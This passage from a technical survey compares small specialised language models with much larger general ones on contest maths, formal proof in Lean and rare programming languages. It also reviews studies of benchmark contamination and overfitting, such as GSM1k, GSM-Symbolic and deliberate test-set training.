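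Teney and colleagues tuned the curves themselves on one set of training data. They then fixed the two resulting curves, described by only 128 numbers, and used them in new models that started from random parameters. In tests across more than 6,000 small models, tuned curves improved results on all seven datasets of text, code and maths.

The maths set had 56 types of question, such as working out the time 516 minutes before 6:04 PM. Tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3% for a generalist trained on every type, and by 3.5 to 7.5% for specialists trained on one type each. The researchers had adjusted the amount of training so that generalists and specialists started from similar accuracy. Curves tuned on maths made models worse at language and code, and most did not help with other types of maths question.

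These experiments don't explain why Code Llama or WizardMath did well, because training a model on narrow data is different from changing its design. They do suggest that specialised models could perform even better for their size. But the models tested had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and Teney and colleagues don't settle whether larger models would benefit too.

The results are also some evidence against the idea of a small set of shared reasoning procedures. If the same procedures served all of maths, a design that helped with one type of question should usually help with others. This evidence is indirect, since two skills could be easiest to learn with different curves and still use the same procedures once learned.

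### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The compression hypothesis and the work of Michaud and colleagues differ most clearly on what limits a small specialised model. Under the compression hypothesis, training quality limits reasoning, and 7 billion parameters or fewer are plenty. If skills depend on other skills, a lack of more basic skills may limit the model, and more data of the same narrow kind would not supply them.

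A decisive experiment would train models of perhaps 1B, 7B and 70B parameters from scratch until they stopped improving. One group would train only on hard problems from a single subject, a second would also train on the simpler skills behind those problems, and a third would add broad text. All the models would then be tested on new reasoning problems that supply every necessary fact, and separately on rare facts. If reasoning needs few parameters, reasoning scores should level off at a small model size while factual recall keeps rising. If a lack of simpler skills is what limits narrow models, the group trained only on hard problems should stay behind at every size. Repeating the runs with tuned activation functions would show whether a better design can replace some of the broader training.

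Hassid and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, with mixed results. Without pretraining, the 14B model did no better than the 7B on MATH-500, as the compression hypothesis predicts, but it did better on LiveCodeBench. Short general pretraining helped the 7B model, which supports the case for broad foundations, but it made the 1.5B model worse.

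## Comparisons with models a hundred times larger: contest maths, formal proof and rare programming languages

By 2026, small specialist models had matched or beaten models a hundred or more times their size on some tests of contest maths and programming, formal proof, and coding in rare programming languages. In all these areas a program can check answers, so developers can throw out wrong training examples and use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning (RL). The problems also need little knowledge of the wider world. Specialists did worse where a task needed broad knowledge or where no program could decide whether an answer was right. In the fairest comparisons on contest maths, they performed like general models closer to ten times their size than a hundred.

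### How Weibo trained VibeThinker

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025 and VibeThinker-3B in June 2026. It built them from two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that were already specialised, a 1.5B model for maths and a 3B model for code.

Xu and colleagues began the 3B model's training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Strong teacher models, which they don't name, wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team removed solutions with wrong answers or code that failed its tests. The model trained five times on all the data, which included some science and ordinary conversation, then twice more on a harder subset. This subset contained only solutions at least 5,000 tokens long, to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

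For each subject, the Weibo team chose the version of the model that found the largest number of valid solutions over several tries, whereas developers often keep the version with the best first-try score at the end of SFT. A wider range of solutions gives RL more to reinforce. The team then averaged the parameters of the chosen versions.

For RL the team used a variant of GRPO that concentrates on half-solved problems. It multiplies every answer's advantage by a weight

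w = exp(−γ × D), with D = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5),

where p is the share of sampled answers that are right and γ sets the strength of the effect. D is zero when half the answers are right and rises towards 0.69 as p approaches 0 or 1. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it solves one time in eight has a weight of 0.73. This partly offsets the extra weight that ordinary GRPO gives to very easy and very hard problems.

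RL covered maths, then code, then science. At the end of the maths stage, the team shifted some reward from long correct answers to short ones while keeping the total the same. For example, correct answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens would receive rewards of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each. The team then collected correct solutions from the model at different stages of RL, trained a single model on them, and finished with RL on following instructions.

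### VibeThinker's scores

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares VibeThinker-1.5B mainly with the original DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model from January 2025. VibeThinker-1.5B beat it by 80.3% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, by 74.4% to 70.0% on AIME 2025, and by 50.4% to 41.7% on HMMT 2025, a harder student contest. VibeThinker-1.5B's base model had scored 6.7%, 4.3% and 0.6%. The extra training cost about $7,800 in processor time, excluding the pretraining of the base model. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, scoring 71.5% to VibeThinker-1.5B's 46.7%.

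Xu and colleagues compared the 3B model with much newer models. In the table, IMO-AnswerBench is a set of 400 olympiad-level maths problems, and OJBench is a set of hard competition programming problems.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) | Kimi K2.5 (1,000B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3% | 73.8% | 90.2% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
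| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 48.7% | 78.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2% | 62.0% | 80.8% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| OJBench | 38.6% | 23.5% | 48.4% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 76.2% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 87.6% |

VibeThinker-3B was close to DeepSeek V3.2 on the first four tests, but 12 to 17 points behind the three large models on GPQA-Diamond. Xu and colleagues explain the science gap with their compression hypothesis, that knowledge needs more parameters than reasoning does. But the hypothesis doesn't predict the model's gap of 10 to 16 points on OJBench, where a program can check every answer and general knowledge should matter little.

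The team also tested VibeThinker-3B on 32 problems from eight contests that the programming site LeetCode ran between 25 April and 31 May 2026, shortly before the model's release. The model wrote four Python programs for each problem, and 123 of the 128 (96.1%) passed all the hidden tests. All 128 programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed, as did 124 from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 122 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also got 12 of 16 programs right, probably because all eight models failed the same hard problem. Only 98 of GLM-5's programs passed, although it led VibeThinker by 5 points on LiveCodeBench, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of programming test.

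### Are these comparisons fair?

VibeThinker-3B and the three large models scored within 2.5 points of each other on AIME 2026, less than the 3.3 points that each of its 30 problems is worth. Xu and colleagues averaged VibeThinker's score over 64 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck in individual answers. The organisers' choice of problems still adds a standard error of up to √(0.943 × 0.057 / 30), or 4.2 points. AIME 2026 can't rank these models because they all scored so close to 100%. On harder tests, which can separate them, VibeThinker-3B usually scored lower than the large models.

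The rivals' scores come from their developers' reports and from public leaderboards, so prompts, answer lengths, marking and even the version of a test may have differed. In their report on the 1.5B model, Xu and colleagues note that LiveCodeBench v6 has two versions, one with 131 problems and one with 454, and that the longer version generally gives higher scores. They used the shorter version and suspected that some rivals' scores came from the longer one.

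Some of VibeThinker-3B's best scores require far more computation. With a method called claim-level reliability assessment, its AIME 2026 score rises to 97.1%. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five key claims from each, and tries to confirm or refute them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that pass this check, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim cuts the weight from 1 to 0.8^5, or 0.33. The method selects the answer with the greatest total weight. The table above omits these scores because the rivals' scores don't use the same method.

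Parameter counts also exaggerate the difference in the compute needed to run the models. DeepSeek V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 37 billion of 671 billion). It needs over 200 times as much storage as VibeThinker-3B, but only about 12 times as much compute per token.

### Limite 1B: a maths model trained from scratch

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) at the company Paradigma have since retested VibeThinker-3B to compare it with Limite, their own maths model with a third as many parameters. In *Limite 1B*, they report that VibeThinker-3B scored 93.9% on AIME 2026 and 88.2% on HMMT 2025, each about a point or less below Weibo's own figures. The table below includes three harder tests, one of which, ArXivMath, uses research-level questions from recent papers. An asterisk marks a score the team took from a leaderboard or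 a developer's report.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Apex Shortlist | BeyondAIME | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite | 1B | 94.0% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 74.3% | 25.1% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 93.9% | 79.0% | 46.4% | 72.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 89.7%* | 72.9%* | 32.5%* | 61.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 89.2% | 77.1% | 40.2% | 71.0% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 99.2%* | 92.5%* | 68.1%* | | 56.7%* |

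Qwen3.5-4B scores 89.7% on AIME 2026 here and 84.0% in Weibo's table. That 5.7-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between competing models.

Prignano and colleagues trained Limite from random parameters, whereas VibeThinker was built on a general model. They used 237 billion tokens, of which 46% were problems with solutions, 19% synthetic texts such as textbooks and lecture notes, and 35% filtered web pages. They then distilled VibeThinker-3B into Limite using 5.5 million of VibeThinker-3B's solutions. At each position, Limite learned from the probabilities VibeThinker gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which are more informative than the single token VibeThinker wrote.

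Limite scored 81.7% on AIME 2026 after distillation. Further training, mainly reinforcement learning and short rounds of supervised fine-tuning on its weakest topics, raised that to 94.0%. The final model beat its teacher on the three hardest contest-style tests in the table, though some of the solutions used in later training came from larger Qwen models.

The team estimates that training Limite took 1.7 × 10^21 operations, about a five-hundredth of what Llama 2 70B took. The estimate excludes RL and the computation that went into VibeThinker. But Limite's answers are long, averaging about 30,000 tokens on AIME 2026. An answer of that length takes as much computation as a 440-token answer from a 70B model.

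GLM-5.2 was about 5 points ahead of Limite on AIME 2026, 17 ahead on the Apex Shortlist and 32 ahead on ArXivMath. Prignano and colleagues say that Limite may struggle with knowledge of the mathematical literature, which would help explain the ArXivMath gap. Limite can fail completely outside maths. When asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it replied that a cell divides into two cells, which can each divide into two.

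### Formal proof: a small specialist against a large one

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can't pass by guessing the right final answer. Repeated attempts also help, because the checker automatically identifies any correct proof among them.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4B model that proved 86.1% of the 244 theorems in the MiniF2F test set when it had 32 tries at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, about 167 times larger, proved 82.4%. The lead is nine theorems, or about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance, though a paired test might show otherwise.

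This result also says little about specialists and general models, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is itself a specialist in Lean. DeepSeek released it in April 2025, 14 months before *Pythagoras-Prover* appeared. Within each family of provers, the larger model still did better with 32 tries:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B: 75.6% | 671B: 82.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B: 84.6% | 32B: 88.1% |
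| Pythagoras-Prover | 4B: 86.1% | 32B: 89.8% |

DeepSeek gained 7 points by making its prover almost a hundred times larger. The newer 4B model scored 10 points higher than DeepSeek's 7B model, so better training raised the score more than size did on this test. Leang and colleagues used the 32B Goedel prover to write proofs, kept those that Lean accepted, and trained on easy theorems before hard ones. Reinforcement learning added only a little. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university-level problems, the project's best result was 93 proofs, but these came from the 32B model.

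*MathAdv* (2026) compares specialists with general models on proofs in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9% of the theorems, compared with 10.9% for the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older prover with only 7 billion parameters, proved 11.3%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, and 16.6% with a search procedure that uses Lean's feedback. The two best results relied on interaction with Lean, so some of the specialists' lead may come from that interaction rather than from training.

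### Correct form and correct meaning

Someone has to translate a theorem from ordinary language into Lean before it can be proved there. Lean can check that the translation is valid code, but not that it means the same as the original. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the original theorem assumed that a subgroup K was normal in a larger subgroup H. Lean accepted a generated version with the stronger assumption that K was normal in the whole group G.

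Pu and colleagues built an 8B translator, MathForm-8B, from Qwen3-8B. They gave it a reward during RL only if its translation compiled and another language model judged the meaning correct. On average over six tests, with eight tries per theorem, it did better than larger general models at producing code that compiles, but not at preserving meaning:

| Model | Compiles | Compiles with the right meaning |
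|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 27.3% | 17.1% |
| MathForm-8B | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 86.3% | 83.4% |

When the two large models produced a translation that compiled, it nearly always had the right meaning. For about one theorem in six, MathForm-8B produced at least one translation that compiled but none with the right meaning. Most of its deficit comes from combinatorics, where it produced a translation that compiled for 93% of the theorems but got the meaning right for only 47%, while Qwen3.7-Plus got the meaning right for 87%. On the easiest of three algebra tests, however, MathForm-8B got the meaning right more often, by 97% to 92%.

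The scores for meaning are less certain than those for compiling because they depend on an AI judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 89% of a sample of 200 translations, and a model allowed eight tries has eight chances of having a wrong translation accepted. Pu and colleagues used a smaller judge from the same family to calculate rewards, so any errors the two judges share would probably have favoured MathForm-8B, but it still trailed.

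### Rare programming languages

For a rare language, the specialist's advantage is much simpler to explain. General models have hardly seen the language.

Particle physicists use the programming language FORM to process formulas with millions or billions of terms. Its rules differ from those of ordinary programming languages. For example, it has no built-in command for differentiation, so programmers have to write rules that find and replace each pattern. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,633 examples, which took about 35 minutes on one processor. On 664 tasks with a known output, the fine-tuned model scored 97.7%. GLM-5.2, which Chargeishvili lists at 756 billion parameters with 40 billion in use per token, scored 75.5%. The large models had part of a FORM syntax guide in their prompts, and the fine-tuned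 model did not.

The 304B DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote the programs for many of the training examples, but scored 62.3% on the same test, 35 points below the model trained on them. Chargeishvili ran its programs through FORM, discarded those that failed, and had GLM-5.2 check that each remaining program followed its instruction. Reliable checking therefore made it possible to get good training data from a model that was weak at the task.

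The results were less clear on 100 looser instructions, which describe a goal without spelling out every step. On these, 83% of the specialist's programs ran, against 65% for the best large model, GLM-5.3. But a program can run and still compute the wrong thing. On the 89 tasks where the output could be compared with a reference, the specialist matched it 18.0% of the time and the best large models 5.6%. Many of the instructions were too vague to have one right answer. Chargeishvili warns that the specialist may have learned some arbitrary habits of the reference programs, because a similar process produced its training data.

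The large models were slightly ahead on two smaller tests, but neither gap was statistically significant. GLM-5.2 led 22.0% to 14.6% on 41 tutorial programs, and GLM-5.3 led 59.1% to 50.0% on 22 multi-step problems. Every model had only one attempt, whereas a coding assistant would normally read FORM's error messages and try again.

The mix of examples mattered more than their number. Another version of the 8B model, trained only on 2,465 fully specified tasks, scored 96.1% on the main test, but only 29% of the programs it wrote for the 100 looser instructions ran. Training on half of the mixed set, which had slightly fewer examples, gave 83% on an earlier version of the test with looser instructions.

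Pharo, a descendant of Smalltalk, is another rare language, with about 2,000 public GitHub repositories compared with about 26 million for Python. Even "if" and "while" are ordinary methods in Pharo rather than part of the syntax, so experience with other languages helps less than usual. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) gave open code models of 0.5B to 7B continued pretraining and fine-tuning on Pharo. They report that these specialists filled in missing code more accurately than code models over 60 times larger. The large models in the study included the 480B version of Qwen3 Coder. The compressed 7B specialist needs only 4.3 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a recent laptop.

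### Specialisation or general progress?

A new small model can beat an old large one without being a specialist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from July 2024, scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 51.9% on MATH after instruction tuning. A year earlier, Llama 2 70B had scored 56.8% and 13.5% without instruction tuning. DeepSeekMath 7B, one of the best small specialists of early 2024, had scored 51.7% on MATH, and a general model of similar size matched that score within about half a year.

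Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated how fast general models improve for their size. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective number is how many parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need for the same performance. Among the best open models, density doubled roughly every three to three and a half months. At the slower rate, the size needed for a given score falls tenfold in just under a year, which fits the step from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.1 8B.

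This trend overlaps with specialisation. The estimate relies partly on the benchmarks MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, and developers of general models increasingly add maths and code to their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models lose nearly all of their lead over older ones on GSM8K once both get the same maths training.

General progress explains only part of VibeThinker-3B's results. DeepSeek V3.2 came out about six months earlier, and at the slower density rate, six months would reduce the necessary size by a factor of about 3.3. VibeThinker-3B is 12 times smaller than DeepSeek V3.2, even counting only the parameters that DeepSeek V3.2 uses for each token.

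Progress over time has less effect on comparisons with general models released in the same months. Prignano and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B beat Qwen3.5-4B by 4 to 14 points on the four contest-style tests. It matched or beat Gemma 4 31B on all four but was 6 points behind it on ArXivMath. In published scores, the general model Qwen3.6-27B was slightly ahead of VibeThinker-3B on AIME 2026 and 5 points ahead on HMMT 2026. Specialised training made a 3B model about as good at contest maths as general models nine or ten times its size, a similar ratio to 2023.

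General progress in language models can't explain the FORM result. Qwen3-8B dates from 2025 and is older than the large models its tuned version beat. Before tuning, it scored 0% on the 664 tasks.

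## Retests on fresh and altered problems

The four tests behind the 2023 claims had been public since 2021, so developers could prepare models for them, and the problems could end up in training data by accident. Researchers have since retested many models on new problems of the same type. Small models often scored lower on the new problems, and their scores usually fell more than those of the strongest general models. On grade-school maths, though, the drops were smaller than the maths specialists' leads over Llama 2 70B.

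### Three ways to inflate a score

Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

A model can also train on huge numbers of problems in the test's style, such as MetaMath's many rewrites of the official training problems. This training teaches real skill, but some of that skill may work only on problems similar to those in the test.

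Finally, developers save many versions of a model during training and may release the one with the best test score, which is partly luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 3 points above their true level, even if the training data contained no test problems.

New problems of the same type help detect recalled answers and lucky choices. They are worse at detecting the effects of practice, because a model trained on a test's style will also do well on new problems in that style. Problems with changed wording, numbers or conditions are a harder check, and different kinds of problem are harder still.

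### WizardMath's filter

The WizardMath team tried to remove contamination from its GPT-4 rewrites before training. For each GSM8K and MATH test question, it found the five closest training questions with an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. GPT-4 then judged how similar these were to the test question, and the team removed the top two matches.

*WizardMath* reports that this filtering removed 30,000 of 448,000 questions. The two tests have 6,319 questions between them, so removing two matches for each would remove at most 12,638. The team evidently filtered more heavily than its description implies. The paper also reports that rewriting did not make the training questions more similar to the test questions.

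Many developers remove only training text that shares a long run of words with a test problem. WizardMath's filter is better because it can also catch reworded copies. But it could miss a training problem that has the same mathematics as a test problem and a different story, since the embedding model might not place the two close together. It could also miss some copies when a test problem has more than five. This could happen if an original training problem resembled a test problem, because GPT-4 rewrote each original many times.

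The filter also covers only the fine-tuning questions, so it can't remove test problems from the pretraining data of Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, or from the training data of GPT-4, which wrote the solutions. It doesn't stop developers from training a model on questions in the test's style or choosing a version by its test score.

### GSM1k: newly written problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models overfit to GSM8K, meaning that they do better on it than on other equally hard problems. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, commissioned 1,205 new problems called GSM1k. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without using chatbots. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem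 for which the two answers differed. The project cost about $180,000, and the team kept the problems private to keep them out of training data.

GSM8K and GSM1k seem to be about equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both.

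The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's small Phi models and the Mistral models overfitted at almost every size. The Yi, Gemma, Code Llama and Xwin families (Xwin includes Xwin-Math) showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading general models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Some small models were therefore a few points further behind the best large ones than their GSM8K scores had suggested.

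A small drop in a single model's score could be chance. If a model's true score is 75% on both tests, the difference between its two results has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a drop of 3 points isn't statistically significant. A consistent drop across a family of models is more convincing.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model. They suggest instead that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not it has seen the test.

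Models that gave the GSM8K test problems a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so leaked problems probably explain some of the overfitting.

Leaked test problems don't explain all of the overfitting. The Llemma models gave the test problems a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models hardly overfitted. Math-Shepherd 7B, built on Mistral 7B, was among the most overfitted models, although it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Like WizardMath, it was trained with reinforcement learning that scored each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scoring model passed on information about correct reasoning for GSM8K problems, even if the problems were never in the training data.

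### Changed names, numbers and conditions

Researchers can also alter existing problems, which takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then fills each template 50 times. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mathstral, a 7B maths specialist from Mistral AI, lost several points, while OpenAI's GPT-4o lost almost nothing. The gap between them grew when the problems had extra conditions.

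Both small and large models did badly when a problem contained an irrelevant detail. In one example, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Details like this cut scores by up to 65%.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. One version of each problem can still be solved by the original method, while the other needs a different method. On the second version, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. These are general reasoning models, so the weakness is not limited to maths specialists. The altered problems may also be harder than the originals, which would explain some of the drop.

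*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 522 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. On the original problems, the specialist Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solved 60 and the much larger GPT-4 solved 59. Two other 7B maths models, NuminaMath and the reinforcement-learning version of DeepSeekMath, solved 54 and 45. GPT-4o solved 101 and o1-preview solved 219, so the small specialists had caught up with an older general model but not newer ones.

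The original problems date from 1938 to 2023 and are widely available online, so Gulati and colleagues wrote programs that generate new versions of 100 of them. All the new versions have different variable names and wording, and 37 also have different numbers. All 19 models tested on both did worse on the new versions. Relative to their original scores, GPT-4o fell by 36% and a 32B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell by 37.5%. The paper gives o1-preview's fall as 46.8% in the abstract but 17% in the results. Large general models can also owe part of their scores to familiar problems.

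### Extra tests and newer problems for programming

HumanEval has so few tests per problem that a program with a bug can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates more tests automatically. The extended version of HumanEval has about 80 times as many tests as the original, and it lowered some models' scores by more than a quarter.

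Two specialised 34B models built on Code Llama, WizardCoder and Phind, beat ChatGPT on the extended test but not on the original. The extra tests catch faulty programs, but the problems are the same, so a model that has memorised a correct solution will still pass.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects dated problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. To guard against memorisation, testers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data was collected. DeepSeek's 33B coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier problems.

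Jain and colleagues also compared scores on LiveCodeBench with scores on the extended HumanEval. Some models did well on both, but others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well on HumanEval and much worse on LiveCodeBench's newer problems. For example, DeepSeek's 1.3B coding model solved about 60% of the extended HumanEval but only about 26% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems. The different style of contest problems doesn't explain why the scores of fine-tuned open models fell further than those of general models with similar HumanEval scores. Jain and colleagues suspect that the open models had overfitted to HumanEval.

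This is a serious concern for specialists tuned on short synthetic exercises, such as WizardCoder. It matters less for Code Llama - Python 7B, which did not train on such exercises. But that model only narrowly beat Llama 2 70B, so even a little overfitting could account for much of its advantage.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Many specialised models released since 2024 are built on Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced none of the problems in a set published after Qwen2.5's release. The MATH-500 questions were therefore almost certainly in its training data.

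Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. A specialised model built on Qwen2.5 may therefore gain points on MATH-500 by making better use of what the base model memorised.

This casts doubt on some of the evidence that a little training can bring out a skill. In the 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues, some of the Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 could have come from remembered problems. In the comparison by Hassid and colleagues, a fully pretrained Qwen2.5 7B model beat one with no pretraining by 14 points on MATH-500. Remembered problems could also explain part of that gap, but not most of it, because the gap was 21 points on recent contest problems.

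Contamination is less of a concern in the 2023 comparisons. Llama 2 7B and 70B had the same pretraining data, so both were trained on any test problems it contained. Only contamination in the specialists' later training could have favoured them alone.

### Training on the test on purpose

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to see how much contamination can raise a score. They trained the first on 15,000 clean examples. They trained the second on about 13,700 examples, made up of 10,000 clean ones plus three copies of every problem from six tests, with solutions. They trained the third on 1.2 million clean examples.

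| Test | 15,000 clean | 13,700 including the tests | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 50.8% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Minerva | 34.0% | 44.5% | 37.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Average | 42.5% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

(The last two GPQA-Diamond scores are worked out from the averages.)

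Training on the tests added 10.8 points, while training on 80 times as much clean data added 18.7, so a large gain is not in itself a sign of contamination. The contaminated model still failed 60% of the AIME problems, although it had trained on each one about 15 times, with three copies of each problem and five passes through the data. Solutions from reasoning models can run to thousands of tokens, which makes them hard to memorise.

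Contamination can lift a small model's score above a larger model's. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave several reasoning models a final round of training on half the questions from each of the six tests. An 8B model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, slightly above the 59.8% of a 14B model that had not had this extra training.

Contamination is also hard to detect from outside. Given one question a model had trained on and one it had not, the best detection method identified the trained-on question 89% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. This fell to 72% after 156 steps of GRPO on clean problems, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. After a shorter GRPO run of 64 steps, scores were still inflated by about 7 points on average.

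Wang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO put on each update. When they removed clipping, one common detection method worked almost as well as before. WizardMath, DeepSeekMath and VibeThinker were all trained with PPO, GRPO or a variant, so a clean result from a detector would be weak evidence that they are uncontaminated.

The fragment test has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues tried a version of it on their contaminated model before any reinforcement learning, and the test did little better than guessing, at 53%. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the solution from the question, so the model doesn't need to learn the question's wording. A model that fails to complete a question may therefore still be contaminated, although completing it, as Qwen2.5 did, is strong evidence of contamination.

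### How much leakage it takes

Accidental leaks are more likely in pretraining. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the number of problems solved, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of its training text.

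The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero. With 1,000 copies, raising the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) from 0 to 1 also cut scores by a factor of up to 40, because one unlikely token can make a model depart from a memorised solution. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of the contamination.

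Some of these results make contamination a less likely explanation for the specialists' leads. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies of the test problems, so a leak in Llama 2's pretraining data should have helped the 70B model at least as much as the 7B. Heavily contaminated models also got worse at predicting the test solutions after fine-tuning on the official MATH training problems, which is a normal step in making a maths specialist. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these models had partly forgotten the leaked solutions while getting better at predicting solutions to new problems.

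But models this small can't solve competition problems, so they had to rely mostly on memory. A larger model may learn a method from a leaked solution as well as the solution itself. Gulati and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned a model on the original Putnam problems. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on 100 of the originals and from 12% to 33% on the altered versions. Some of the improvement carried over to the altered problems, but most of it was specific to the originals.

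### Small models that held up on new problems

The most direct evidence that a small model can match Llama 2 70B on new problems comes from Phi-2, a 2.7B model that Microsoft trained partly on synthetic, textbook-style text, though it isn't a pure maths specialist. Phi-2 overfitted to GSM8K and scored 6 points lower on GSM1k, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues describe that result as similar to that of Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

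The leading maths specialists had a bigger margin. The table below shows each specialist's GSM8K score minus 8 points, the largest drop in the GSM1k study, alongside Llama 2 70B's unadjusted 56.8%.

| Model | GSM8K score | After an 8-point drop | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 7B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 1.7 points |
| Xwin-Math 7B | 82.6% | 74.6% | 17.8 points |
| WizardMath 7B v1.1 | 83.2% | 75.2% | 18.4 points |
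| WizardMath 7B, revised paper | 84.1% | 76.1% | 19.3 points |

MetaMath's lead would shrink to less than one standard error, but the other three would still be far ahead. The calculation favours Llama 2 70B by assuming that its score would not drop. But it also assumes that none of the specialists overfitted more than the worst model in the study, and it applies only to grade-school problems. MATH has no equally simple allowance, and altered problems have caused larger drops there.

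The best evidence for newer specialists comes from problems published shortly before a model's release. VibeThinker-3B, for example, passed 96.1% of its attempts at problems from the LeetCode contests of April and May 2026. Its base model, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024 and so could not have memorised those problems.

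## Transfer to other problems and other abilities

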